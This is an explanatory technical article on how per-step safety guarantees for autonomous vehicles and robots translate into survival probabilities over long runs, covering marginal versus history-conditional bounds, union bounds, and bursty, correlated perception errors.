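# How per-step safety guarantees weaken over long operating horizons

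## What is a per-step guarantee, and what does a long run require?

A per-step safety guarantee is a bound on the probability that an automated system goes wrong during one cycle of its control loop, in which it reads its sensors, makes a decision and moves slightly. Engineers derive such bounds for self-driving cars, drones, landing aids and robots whose software includes neural networks, which are functions that a computer fits to example data. A typical guarantee is that the system is safe with probability at least 0.999 at each step. The people who ride in these machines or license them care about safety over a longer period, such as a flight, a working day or the lifetime of a vehicle. At thirty cycles a second, a machine takes thousands of steps in a few minutes, and a small chance of failure at each step can add up to a large chance of failure over the run.

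How much a per-step guarantee weakens over a long run depends on what it promises and on how failures at different steps are related. Reliability engineers had to convert the failure rates of parts into those of whole missions long before neural networks. Learned perception makes the conversion harder because a network tends to fail on particular kinds of input, and consecutive inputs in a moving vehicle are similar, so failures tend to cluster.

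### The control loop

For example, a car might be travelling at 50 km/h when a broken-down van comes into view 40 metres ahead. A camera on the car records 30 frames a second and sends each one to a perception network, which outputs whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is. A controller turns that output into a brake command, the car slows down or fails to, and the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place. Each pass through this cycle is a step.

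Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the same loop as four equations:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state at step $t$ (for the car, its distance from the van and its speed), and $e_t$ is everything else that affects the image, such as light or rain. The sensor $g$ produces the image $o_t$, the network $h$ produces an estimate $\hat{s}_t$ of the state, the control policy $\pi$ outputs an action $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ determine the car's next state. The only source of randomness is $e_t$, which Peper and colleagues draw from a fixed distribution at each step.

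Engineers call the loop closed because the network's output affects its later input. If the network misses the van at one step, the car is closer and still moving fast at the next, and the network receives an image it would not have received had it detected the van. Frames recorded by a well-driven car therefore under-represent the situations that follow a mistake.

### Perception errors and violations

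A perception error is a wrong output from the network at one step. A violation occurs when the system breaks its safety requirement, which in this example means that the car hits the van.

At 50 km/h the car covers about 46 centimetres between frames. For its braking capacity, we can use the European Commission's assumptions in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles: 0.1 seconds to start an emergency stop, another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then a deceleration of 6 m/s². (The Commission applies these figures to road users who cut in, but the physics is the same.) The car must then begin its stop at least 1.41 seconds before impact, when it is just under 20 metres from the van. That leaves about 20 metres to spare, or 44 frames. One missed frame uses up about half a metre of this margin and does no harm. If a single detection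 is enough to start the braking and the braking then continues, the car can still stop after 44 consecutive misses, but after 45 it hits the van.

Real vehicles have a further safety margin because a tracker keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a stopped-car case of this kind for a laser-scanning detector running at 10 frames a second. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, braking must then lapse for another 0.48 seconds (five frames) before a collision becomes unavoidable, so it takes at least 14 missed frames to create the hazard. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary test frames, which the paper raises to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more misses among the 55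 frames of a braking manoeuvre is at most $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one manoeuvre in 87,000. Some of those manoeuvres would still end safely, since 14 scattered misses need not cause a dangerous lapse in braking. This result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent.

Many perception errors also do no harm because the surrounding situation is not dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the probability that the situation is dangerous. With highway driving data, only 19.9% of severe errors could lead to a vehicle failure. The risk of collision also depends on how long errors last. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the lead car in a larger share of frames reduced collisions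 only up to a share of about 75%, and the length of the stretches without any detection mattered far more.

Violations also happen without perception errors, for example on an icy road or when the controller chooses badly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) sets the driving policy's failure rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ when the car detects a hazard correctly and in time, and between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ when it detects the hazard late. These rates are assumed, not measured, but separating them is sensible because a perception error makes a violation more likely, by a factor that somebody has to estimate.

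### What "0.999 at each step" can mean

Let $B_t$ be the bad event at step $t$, either a perception error or a violation according to what the guarantee covers. The weakest reading of "safe with probability 0.999 at each step" is marginal:

$$P(B_t) \le 0.001 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This probability averages over everything that may have happened before step $t$, with all vans and weather conditions in their usual proportions. Testing a network on a random sample of frames supports a claim of this kind but no stronger one.

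A guarantee conditional on the current state demands more:

$$P(B_t \mid s_t = s) \le 0.001 \quad \text{for every safe state } s.$$

Good performance at 40 metres can no longer make up for bad performance at 15 metres. The strictest version conditions on the whole history. It requires the bound to hold at step $t$ whatever the states, images and errors up to that point, as long as no violation has occurred yet. When $B_t$ is a violation, this version bounds the conditional hazard.

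If the bound holds for every history, it also holds on average over the histories that lead to a given state, and then on average over states. So the history-conditional guarantee implies the state-conditional one, which implies the marginal one, assuming a collision ends the run. The reverse implications do not hold in general.

The marginal guarantee can hold while the history-conditional one fails. Suppose that one van in a thousand has a surface the network cannot detect in any frame, and that the network detects every other van in every frame. In each of the first 45 frames of the approach, the probability of a miss is exactly 0.001, so the network is "correct with probability 0.999 at each step" in the marginal sense. But after one miss, the probability of another in the next frame is 1, because only undetectable vans produce misses. The car hits one van in a thousand. If misses were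 independent at the same rate, a collision, which takes 45 misses in a row, would have probability $10^{-135}$. A test on randomly chosen frames gives 99.9% accuracy in both cases.

The same gap appears if $B_t$ is the collision itself. The unconditional probability of a collision is at most 0.001 at every step, but a car that has already missed the van on 45 frames is certain to collide before the end of the third second.

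Whether the state-conditional guarantee holds in this example depends on what the state includes. If the state is only distance and speed, the guarantee holds at the first frame but fails at 25 metres and 50 km/h, because only cars that have been missing the van ever reach that state. If the state also includes the van's surface, the guarantee fails from the first frame for the van that the cars keep missing. The equations of Peper and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing $e_t$ afresh at each step. Once $s_t$ is known, the past then gives no further information about the next image, so conditioning on the state is as good as conditioning on the history. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but the van's paint stays the same from frame to frame, so it has to be part of $s_t$ for the model to be right.

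Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for real detectors. They treat position errors due to rain or snow as independent across frames, and errors due to a car's reflective surface as persistent. In their closing discussion, they concede that the independence assumption in their own calculation is appropriate only for typical cars. A detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames too.

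### From frames to hours

The horizon $T$ is the number of steps that a safety claim covers. An episode is one complete run, such as a landing or a drive. A horizon need not match one episode, since a claim about an hour of driving may cover several short drives or part of a long one. The survival probability is the probability that no violation occurs in the first $T$ steps. It cannot rise as $T$ grows, and how fast it falls depends on which of the three guarantees holds.

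At thirty frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 frames. A probability of 0.001 per frame then means an average of 108 bad events an hour, however the events depend on one another. If the events are missed frames, the passengers may never notice, but if they are violations, the car is unusable. If an operator tolerates a 0.001 probability of at least one violation in an hour, splitting it evenly across the frames allows $0.001/108{,}000$, or about 0.00000001, per frame. This allowance is sufficient however the violations depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). It may be stricter than necessary when violations cluster.

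Per-step numbers persist despite this because testing and verification naturally produce them. Test data come as labelled frames. The *VLS Project Report*, by the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, covers a camera system that helps aircraft land. Annotators labelled images from recorded approaches, and the developers summarised the network's errors as percentiles over images. For the validation images from Buochs, the median error in the horizontal image coordinate was 0.5 pixels and the 95th percentile was 23 pixels. These two figures don't show whether the worst images were scattered over many approaches or came one after another in a single approach. The statistical theory behind such figures in effect sets that question aside. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from the European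 aviation regulator and Daedalean, bases performance guarantees on the assumption that the images used in development and those met in operation are independent draws from the same population, but consecutive frames of one approach are far from independent.

Formal verification is kept to short horizons for a different reason. To check one step, a verifier bounds the network's output over a set of possible inputs and passes the result once through the equations of motion. Each further step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous one, so the computation grows and the bounds loosen.

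Operators and regulators measure safety over hours, missions or fleets, because that is how harm accumulates. A footnote to the performance requirements of the European Commission's 2022 regulation (EUR-Lex) gives an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing automated driving systems to market. The criterion is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed definitions in the 2022 regulation and added rules for automated parking, but left the footnote unchanged. Spread over the 108,000 frames in an hour, the criterion comes to about $10^{-12}$ fatalities per frame.

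The stopped-car study shows that a respectable per-frame figure can fall far short of such a target. Salay and colleagues combine the chance of 14 misses with the frequency of stopped cars to bound the probability of a crash from this one hazard at $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame. At their 10 frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound becomes about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 125 hours of driving. Most crashes at 40 km/h are not fatal, and the bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every manoeuvre with 14 misses as a crash. Nearly nine tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes. The detector missed cars slightly less often there than elsewhere (in 4.5% of frames), but the test set had only 67 such frames, so the allowance for sampling error was large.

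## How fast does the chance of never violating fall?

A rate of 0.001 violations per frame averages 108 violations an hour, but that average doesn't determine the probability of an hour with none. A few hours could have very many violations while most have none, or every hour could have about 108. Finding the probability of a clean run requires following the run one step at a time.

Let $S_t$ be the survival probability after $t$ steps, with $S_0 = 1$. A run survives step $t$ if it has survived the first $t-1$ steps and then avoids a violation at step $t$, so

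$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(1-\bar h_t), \qquad \bar h_t = P(\text{violation at step } t \mid \text{no violation before}).$$

Applying this from the first step to the last gives

$$S_T = (1-\bar h_1)(1-\bar h_2)\cdots(1-\bar h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\bar h_t).$$

For example, a run of three steps with hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 survives with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another.

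The bar marks the mean of the conditional hazard $h_t$ over the runs that are still free of violations, which is the mean the product uses. The hazard differs between runs because they may have very different histories. For example, of two cars that have both survived to step $t$, one may have driven on a dry road and the other in fog. The mean over all runs can be different, because the riskiest runs tend to drop out early.

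Bounds on the hazard now turn directly into bounds on survival. If $h_t \le e$ on every safe history, then the mean is at most $e$ too, every factor in the product is at least $1-e$, and

$$S_T \ge (1-e)^T.$$

If instead $h_t \ge e$ on every safe history, every factor is at most $1-e$, and $S_T \le (1-e)^T$. Neither result requires the steps to be independent. Fog may persist and errors may cluster, as long as the bound on the hazard holds on every safe history.

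Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove the upper limit on survival for software agents built on language models. Their exponent counts only occasions when a violation is possible, not every exchange with the user. Similarly, a car's hazard may be far below $e$ on an empty, straight road, so including those frames in $T$ would exaggerate the risk.

### Where a bound on every history comes from

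An upper bound on the hazard after every safe history is hard to establish from a test set, so it usually comes from a model of the dynamics. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, start from known equations of motion in which an independent random disturbance, such as a gust, acts at each step. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds unless the sample behind it happens to be unrepresentative.) They don't know the distribution of the disturbances, so they use a sample of them to look for a region of safe states that the system leaves at the next step with probability at most $\epsilon$, wherever in the region it starts. As long as the system remains in the region, the same bound applies to the next step, so it stays inside for $k$ steps with probability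 at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$.

The bound has to cover every state in the region because nobody knows where the system will be at step 50. Since the disturbances are independent, a bound that holds from every state also holds after every history. Violations at different steps can still depend on one another. For example, a gust that pushes a drone towards the edge of the region also raises the chance of a violation at the next step.

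Wu and colleagues could instead require that no possible disturbance ever push the system out. The hazard would then be zero however long the horizon, but this requirement can be so strict that no region satisfies it. It generally fails for Gaussian noise, which has no largest value. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that a controller may then keep the system in its safe set with high probability at each moment and still accumulate a large risk over a long run.

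The product formula also applies when a robot has only a probability distribution over the places where it might be. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, write the probability of a safe path in this case as a nested product. At each step, they condition on no violation so far by removing the part of the distribution that lies in unsafe places, rescaling the rest to sum to one, and carrying the result forward. No factor exceeds one, so the probability of a safe path can only fall or stay level as the path gets longer.

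### What a marginal guarantee gives

Under a marginal bound of $e$ at each step, the probability of at least one violation in $T$ steps is at most $Te$ by the union bound, so

$$S_T \ge 1 - Te.$$

A marginal guarantee does not support $(1-e)^T$ as a lower bound, although it would be slightly higher than $1-eT$ and never negative. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor past two pillars with a constant but unknown sideways error. With probability 0.1 the error is far enough to the left to hit any pillar on the left, and with probability 0.1 it is far enough to the right to hit any pillar on the right. If both pillars are on the left, a drone that clears one clears the other, so the chance of survival is 0.9. If they are on opposite sides, no error can make the drone hit both, so the chance of survival is 0.8. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 0.81 for either layout, which is too low for pillars on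 the same side and too high for pillars on opposite sides.

Many robot motion planners estimate the collision probability at a series of points along a path, then combine the estimates into a risk for the whole path. Adding the estimates is exact only if no run can collide at two points, and multiplying the survival probabilities is exact if collisions at different points are independent. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that neither condition holds in general. The planner in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) uses the sum. If collisions between the points are ignored, the sum never understates the risk, but multiplication has no such guarantee for a finite number of points.

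Some planners try to estimate the hazard itself. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) describes a planner that fits a Gaussian distribution at each point to the runs that have not yet collided, then multiplies the resulting conditional probabilities. The product formula is exact, but the factors are approximate because obstacles cut pieces out of the distribution of surviving runs, so it is no longer Gaussian. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) also criticises this error. Simulating many complete runs and counting the collisions avoids it, but takes more computation and adds some statistical noise.

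The two pillar layouts have counterparts for any number of steps. Suppose that $e = 0.001$ and that every machine has a timing fault that causes one violation, at a step chosen at random from the first 1,000. Each of those steps then has a violation probability of exactly 0.001, and the probability of no violation in the first $T$ steps is $1 - T/1000$, which reaches zero at step 1,000. Suppose instead that one machine in a thousand is badly calibrated and is in an unsafe state at every step, while the others never are. Each step again has a violation probability of exactly 0.001, but the probability of no violation stays at 0.999 however long the machines run. A fleet that mixes the two designs can have any survival probability in between.

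If we know only that each step has violation probability $e$, the chance of never violating over $T$ steps can be anywhere from $1-Te$ (or zero, once $Te$ exceeds one) to $1-e$. The geometric value $(1-e)^T$ is inside this range, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. If the guarantee is only that each step's violation probability is *at most* $e$, the chance of never violating can be as high as one.

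With the timing fault, the chance of never violating falls faster than the geometric formula predicts because the hazard rises above 0.001. The marginal probability is a fraction of all the machines that ever started, including those that have already failed, while the hazard is a fraction of only those still running without a violation. At step 501 half of the machines remain, so the hazard is 0.002. It reaches 0.01 at step 901 and 1 at step 1,000.

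The table compares these cases for $e = 0.001$.

| Steps | Time at 30 steps a second | Survival if the hazard is always 0.001 | Survival that a marginal bound of 0.001 guarantees | Survival if one machine in 1,000 always violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 seconds | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 33 seconds | 0.368 | 0 (no guarantee) | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 minutes | 0.000045 | 0 (no guarantee) | 0.999 |

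At 100 steps, adding the per-step risks gives nearly the same result as multiplying the per-step survival probabilities. At 1,000 steps, $Te$ has reached one, so the union bound gives no guarantee, while a system with a constant hazard would still survive more than a third of the time. For a crash, which ends the run, much of this gap arises because the union bound adds the full $e$ for every step. Fewer cars remain to crash at later steps, so the unconditional probability of a crash at a late step is below $e$.

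### Half-life and the per-step budget

With a constant hazard $e$, survival is $(1-e)^T$, which for small $e$ is very close to $\exp(-eT)$. It therefore halves at regular intervals, like the activity of a radioactive sample, and the half-life is about

$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{e} \approx \frac{0.693}{e}.$$

At a hazard of 0.001 per step, the chance of never violating halves every 693 steps, or 23 seconds at thirty steps a second. At the same step rate, the half-life is 6.4 hours for a hazard of one in a million and about 267 days of continuous operation for one in a billion. Half of a large fleet would have had at least one violation after one half-life, so a tolerable operating time is much shorter.

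Engineers usually need the calculation in the other direction. They start with the probability $\delta$ of a violation that they can tolerate over $T$ steps and want the per-step figure that achieves it. Setting $(1-e)^T = 1-\delta$ gives

$$e = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T} \approx \frac{\delta}{T} \quad \text{for small } \delta,$$

and the union bound gives exactly $\delta/T$. For a tolerance of 0.001 over an hour of frames, the two allowances differ by only one part in two thousand. When the target is strict, then, proving a bound on the hazard for every history buys almost no extra allowance over a marginal bound. Knowing that violations cluster could buy a great deal. If they always fell in the same runs, as with the badly calibrated machine, 0.001 per frame would be enough for the whole hour. But somebody would have to establish that they do.

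The risk allowance can also vary between steps, because the union bound only requires the allowances to add up to no more than $\delta$. The planner in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* uses this freedom to shift risk between points on the path, which offsets some of the bound's conservatism.

The resulting budgets can be hard to meet with real data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies a controller that learns by trial and error and passes each action through a safety filter. The filter predicts the next state with a model fitted to data and changes the action if the prediction is too close to a limit. It also adds a margin that the model's error should rarely exceed. In a run of 1,000 steps with two limits, the margin can fail on 2,000 occasions, so a total failure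 probability of 0.02 leaves $10^{-5}$ for each.

Kushwaha and Biron set the margin from errors on held-out data. With 2,000 held-out errors, the safest margin the data can justify is the largest of them, and a new error from the same source exceeds it with probability of up to about one in 2,000. Summing this over 2,000 occasions gives a bound of about one, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound for each occasion to $10^{-5}$ takes about 100,000 held-out errors. The filter still had no violations in simulated cart-pole tasks. The summed bound can exceed the true probability of a violation because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of failures, and because exceeding the margin does no harm when the system is far from its limits.

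### Hazards that shrink over time

The hazard may fall towards zero over time, for example because an operator fixes faults as they appear or a machine moves into easier conditions. Over an unlimited run, the chance of never violating stays above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite total.

Suppose that the hazard at step $t$ is at least $e_t$ on every safe history. Since $1-x$ never exceeds $\exp(-x)$, the product formula gives

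$$S_T \le \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-e_t) \le \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big).$$

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, survival falls to zero and a violation is eventually certain. Shen and colleagues state this as a proposition. For example, the hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, given by $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, have a sum that grows slowly but without limit. The survival factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In their product, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves $S_T = 1/(T+1)$. Survival is 0.25 after three steps and about 0.001 after a thousand.

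A gentler version starts near the per-step figure used above, with $h_t = 1/(1000+t)$. The same cancellation gives $S_T = 1000/(1000+T)$, so survival is 0.5 after 1,000 steps and 0.09 after 10,000, compared with 0.000045 after 10,000 steps at a constant hazard of 0.001. Improvement at this pace greatly delays the violation, but survival still falls to 0.01 after 99,000 steps, or 55 minutes.

Now suppose that the hazard at step $t$ is at most $u_t$, that each $u_t$ is below one, and that the $u_t$ have a finite sum. Then survival stays above zero for ever. To see why, pick a step $N$ after which the remaining $u_t$ add up to no more than 1/2. A run that reaches step $N$ safely has, by the union bound, at least an even chance of never violating afterwards. The probability of reaching step $N$ is at least a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too. (Each $u_t$ has to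 be below one because a single step at which violation is certain would bring survival to zero.)

Shen and colleagues use hazards that halve at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) to show that a positive hazard at every step does not by itself make a violation certain. Survival is 0.33 after three steps, not far from the 0.25 of the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, but it then levels off at about 0.289. Because the hazards sum to one, the union bound over the whole run gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which does not show that the limit is positive. They also mention a simpler way to stop the decline, which is to enter a region that the system can never leave and where no violation is possible. A parked car comes close to this, but for a machine that keeps moving under steady noise the hazard may never shrink.

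### Adding up blocks of steps

Some methods guarantee safety for a short block of steps and must then extend the guarantee to a longer run. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for simulated driving in which conditions such as traffic density and other drivers' aggressiveness change between episodes. The method forecasts a set of plausible conditions for the episode, which misses the true conditions with probability at most $\alpha$. For each of the next $n$ steps, it also forecasts a cautious estimate of the clearance to the nearest vehicle. If the set contains the true conditions, the real clearance falls below this estimate with probability at most $q$ at each step. A filter accepts only plans whose forecast clearance stays large enough throughout the block.

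By the union bound, a block fails with probability at most $\alpha + nq$. Tomashevskiy then adds the failure probabilities of consecutive blocks:

$$P(\text{clearance too small at some step up to } T) \le \left\lceil \frac{T}{n} \right\rceil (\alpha + nq),$$

where the brackets round the number of blocks up to a whole number. The bound grows in proportion to time, like $Te$. Grouping the steps does nothing to the contribution of $q$, which comes to about $Tq$ whatever the block length. Only the contribution of $\alpha$ shrinks with longer blocks, because the formula charges it once per block.

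With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.01$, $q = 0.0001$ and $n = 10$, a block fails with probability at most 0.011. A run of 1,000 steps has 100 blocks, and adding their failure bounds gives 1.1, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Multiplying the blocks' survival probabilities would give a lower bound of $0.989^{100}$, or about 0.33, on the chance of never violating, but that requires each block to fail with probability at most 0.011 given that all earlier blocks were safe. Tomashevskiy's assumptions do not ensure this, because a wrong forecast of the conditions stays wrong for the whole episode.

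His setup gives a tighter bound when all 1,000 steps belong to one episode. The conditions stay the same throughout the episode, so the forecast set contains them in every block or in none, and $\alpha$ counts only once. The failure probability is at most $\alpha + Tq = 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11$, so the survival probability is at least 0.89. Both this bound and the blockwise one require the clearance forecasts to hold for the actions the car actually takes, even though the algorithm carries out only the first action of each plan before planning again. Neither bound covers steps where no plan passes the filter and the car falls back on a cautious default such as braking.

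## What changes when errors in consecutive frames are correlated?

If a network has a marginal error rate of 0.01 per frame, its chance of completing 1,000 frames without an error can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on how errors are correlated across frames. Consecutive images of a road are nearly identical, so a network that misses a van in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

### Why errors last

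The conditions that cause errors also usually last longer than one frame. Fog, low sun or a truck that hides half of a cyclist may persist for seconds or minutes, and an unfamiliar vehicle stays unfamiliar for the whole encounter. Lighting may stay the same for an entire run, as in an aircraft-taxiing study described in a later section. According to *TRIM* (2026), which concerns run-time monitors for laser-scanning detectors, failures often develop gradually as an object becomes more hidden, a sensor degrades or a scene becomes more complex. Tracking the network's internal activity over several frames may therefore give a warning that a single frame would not.

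Software that carries information from one frame to the next can prolong an error. In a video from *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a motorcycle briefly hides a car, and the tracker then drifts and loses the car. In a false detection described in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a tracker followed a non-existent object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s.

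Direct measurements of how long errors last on road-vehicle detectors seem to be scarce. *MTBF Model for AVs* reports that a laser-scanning detector had three severe misses in 25,200 recorded frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. The misses lasted 17 frames in total, an average of almost six frames each, or just over a second at five frames a second. If the 17 missed frames had occurred independently, the chance of any two being adjacent would have been about 1%. Three events are too few for a reliable average, and part of the clustering comes from the traffic. A miss counts as severe only when another vehicle is close, and a close vehicle tends to stay close for several frames.

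### A two-state model of bursts

The simplest model of lasting errors has two states, detecting and missing, and the network switches between them at random. The model needs only the long-run share of frames missed, $p$, and the mean length of a burst, $L$. (A burst is a run of consecutive frames on which the network errs.) If a burst ends at each frame with probability $1/L$, it lasts $L$ frames on average. Bursts must also start as often as they end, which fixes the chance of a miss after a detection:

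$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{miss before}) = 1-\frac{1}{L}, \qquad P(\text{miss} \mid \text{detection before}) = \frac{p}{L(1-p)}.$$

Independent errors are the special case $L = 1/(1-p)$, which is barely more than one frame when $p$ is small.

Take $p = 0.01$ and $L = 20$. After a miss, the chance of another miss is 0.95. After a detection, it is about 0.0005. Suppose that a single miss is fatal. A run of 1,000 frames survives if the first frame is a detection and no burst starts in the next 999, so

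$$S_{1000} = 0.99 \times (1-0.000505)^{999} \approx 0.60.$$

With independent errors at the same rate, the probability of surviving a run is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Both cases average ten misses per run, but with bursts, about 40% of the runs have roughly 25 misses each and the rest have none.

Now suppose the system tolerates short gaps, and a violation takes ten misses in a row. With independent errors, a run of ten or more misses starts about once in $10^{20}$ frames. With bursts, a new burst starts once every 2,000 frames on average and reaches its tenth frame with probability $0.95^9$, or 0.63. A dangerous run therefore starts about once every 3,200 frames, or every 106 seconds at thirty frames a second. The probability of surviving 1,000 frames is about 0.73 with bursts and indistinguishable from 1 with independent errors.

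The table gives the average time between dangerous runs for several definitions of a violation, again with 1% of frames missed and thirty frames a second.

| Misses in a row that cause a violation | Independent misses | Bursts of 20 frames on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 2 | 5.6 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 3 | 9.4 hours | 74 seconds |
| 5 | 11 years | 82 seconds |
| 10 | 100 billion years | 106 seconds |

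Correlation therefore helps when a single miss is fatal but harms when a violation takes several misses in a row. With these numbers, it becomes harmful as soon as the system can tolerate one miss. The table also shows that letting the tracker remember an object for one more frame would give a hundredfold gain if misses were independent, but gives only about a 5% gain when they come in bursts.

The bursts don't have to be long to ruin the independent estimate. If ten misses in a row are needed and the mean burst is only two frames, a dangerous run starts about once an hour. In general, a run of at least $k$ misses starts at a rate of

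$$\frac{p}{L}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{k-1}$$

per frame, which is highest when $L = k$. For $k = 10$ the worst mean length is ten frames, with a dangerous run every 86 seconds. Longer bursts make dangerous runs rarer, because the same number of missed frames falls into fewer bursts. With a mean of 100 frames, one starts every six minutes.

In the van example, a collision requires the network to miss the first 45 frames of the approach. The two-state model with $p = 0.01$ and $L = 20$ gives this a probability of $0.01 \times 0.95^{44}$, or about one in a thousand approaches. If the misses were independent, the probability would be $10^{-90}$.

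Some systems deliberately bridge short gaps. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a collision warning for pedestrians that switches on only after a minimum number of consecutive frames with a predicted collision, and switches off only after a minimum number without one. The rule improved results strongly on real camera data with annotated objects, but only slightly on real camera data without annotations.

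### Frequency and duration in simulated driving

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* uses this two-state model in car-following simulations. An automated car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, approaches a vehicle travelling at 7, 10 or 15 m/s and follows it to a red light. The model removes the lead vehicle from the perceived scene for random stretches of time. The simulations covered long-run detection rates from 0 to 1 and mean times in a state of up to ten seconds, with at least 30 runs of each experiment.

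The length of the detection gaps mattered far more than the detection rate. Even with a low rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. The researchers chose the gap lengths by hand, so the experiment shows how Apollo handles gaps of different lengths but not how often a real detector produces them.

In one scenario from the same work, scattered errors were the dangerous ones. A pedestrian crossed the road, and perception detected her in every frame, but in each frame the tracker could lose her identity and treat her as a new object. As the probability of a loss approached 0.5, the planner could no longer estimate her speed or predict her path, and the car did not brake. If estimating her speed took five consecutive frames without a loss, independent losses at a rate of 0.5 would leave only a 3% chance that any given five frames met that condition. If the losses came in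 long bursts, there would also be long stretches without one. In the car-following scenario, by contrast, the other vehicle was always directly ahead, so the car could brake for it without predicting a path.

A burst can also do harm after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates a vehicle ahead that temporarily vanishes from perception. On a highway, losing the vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the distance between the vehicles fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally. A calculation that counts only the missed frames would leave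 out the controller's recovery time.

### Estimating the model from recorded drives

A perception error model takes the true scene and returns what a perception system would report, including its errors. It lets engineers simulate driving without simulating the sensors. Many earlier models included some dependence on time, using hidden Markov models or recurrent neural networks, but they are hard to compare because most of the data behind them is private.

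Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted the two-state model to public data in *PEM*. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes and used human annotations to check which objects it had detected. The two transition probabilities come from how often a detected object stayed detected and how often a missed one stayed missed. The researchers estimated them separately for four levels of visibility and for zones around the car, each covering 30 degrees and ten metres of distance. For zones with little data, they also drew on data from neighbouring zones.

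They then ran three scenarios 500 times with each of three sensor set-ups. With laser scanning, alone or combined with camera and radar, the car never came within a metre of an obstacle. With only a camera, it came that close in 99.2% of runs with a jaywalking pedestrian and in 61.6% of runs behind a slower vehicle. Detection rates alone would not have revealed the pedestrian problem, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but estimated her position so inaccurately that the software did not recognise the danger.

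This model probably understates how long errors last. Its transition probabilities depend on an object's zone and visibility, so two cars in the same place have the same chance of staying undetected even if one has a surface that reflects no laser light. Piazzoni and colleagues list colour and material among the causes of errors but leave both out of their fitted model, and they name weather as an extension. The recordings also have human annotations only every half second, so a burst of errors lasting a few frames can begin and end between two annotations.

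*EMPERROR* (2024) is a generative neural network that imitates a real detector's errors given the whole scene. It reproduced them better than a simple baseline that drew Gaussian noise independently of the surroundings and could give objects implausible speeds. If errors depend on the surroundings, they will tend to last as long as the surroundings do.

### Faults that never clear

In the two-state model, every burst of errors eventually ends and every network eventually enters another. If one miss is fatal, the probability of survival therefore still falls towards zero, but more slowly than with independent errors. The result is different when machines differ persistently from one another.

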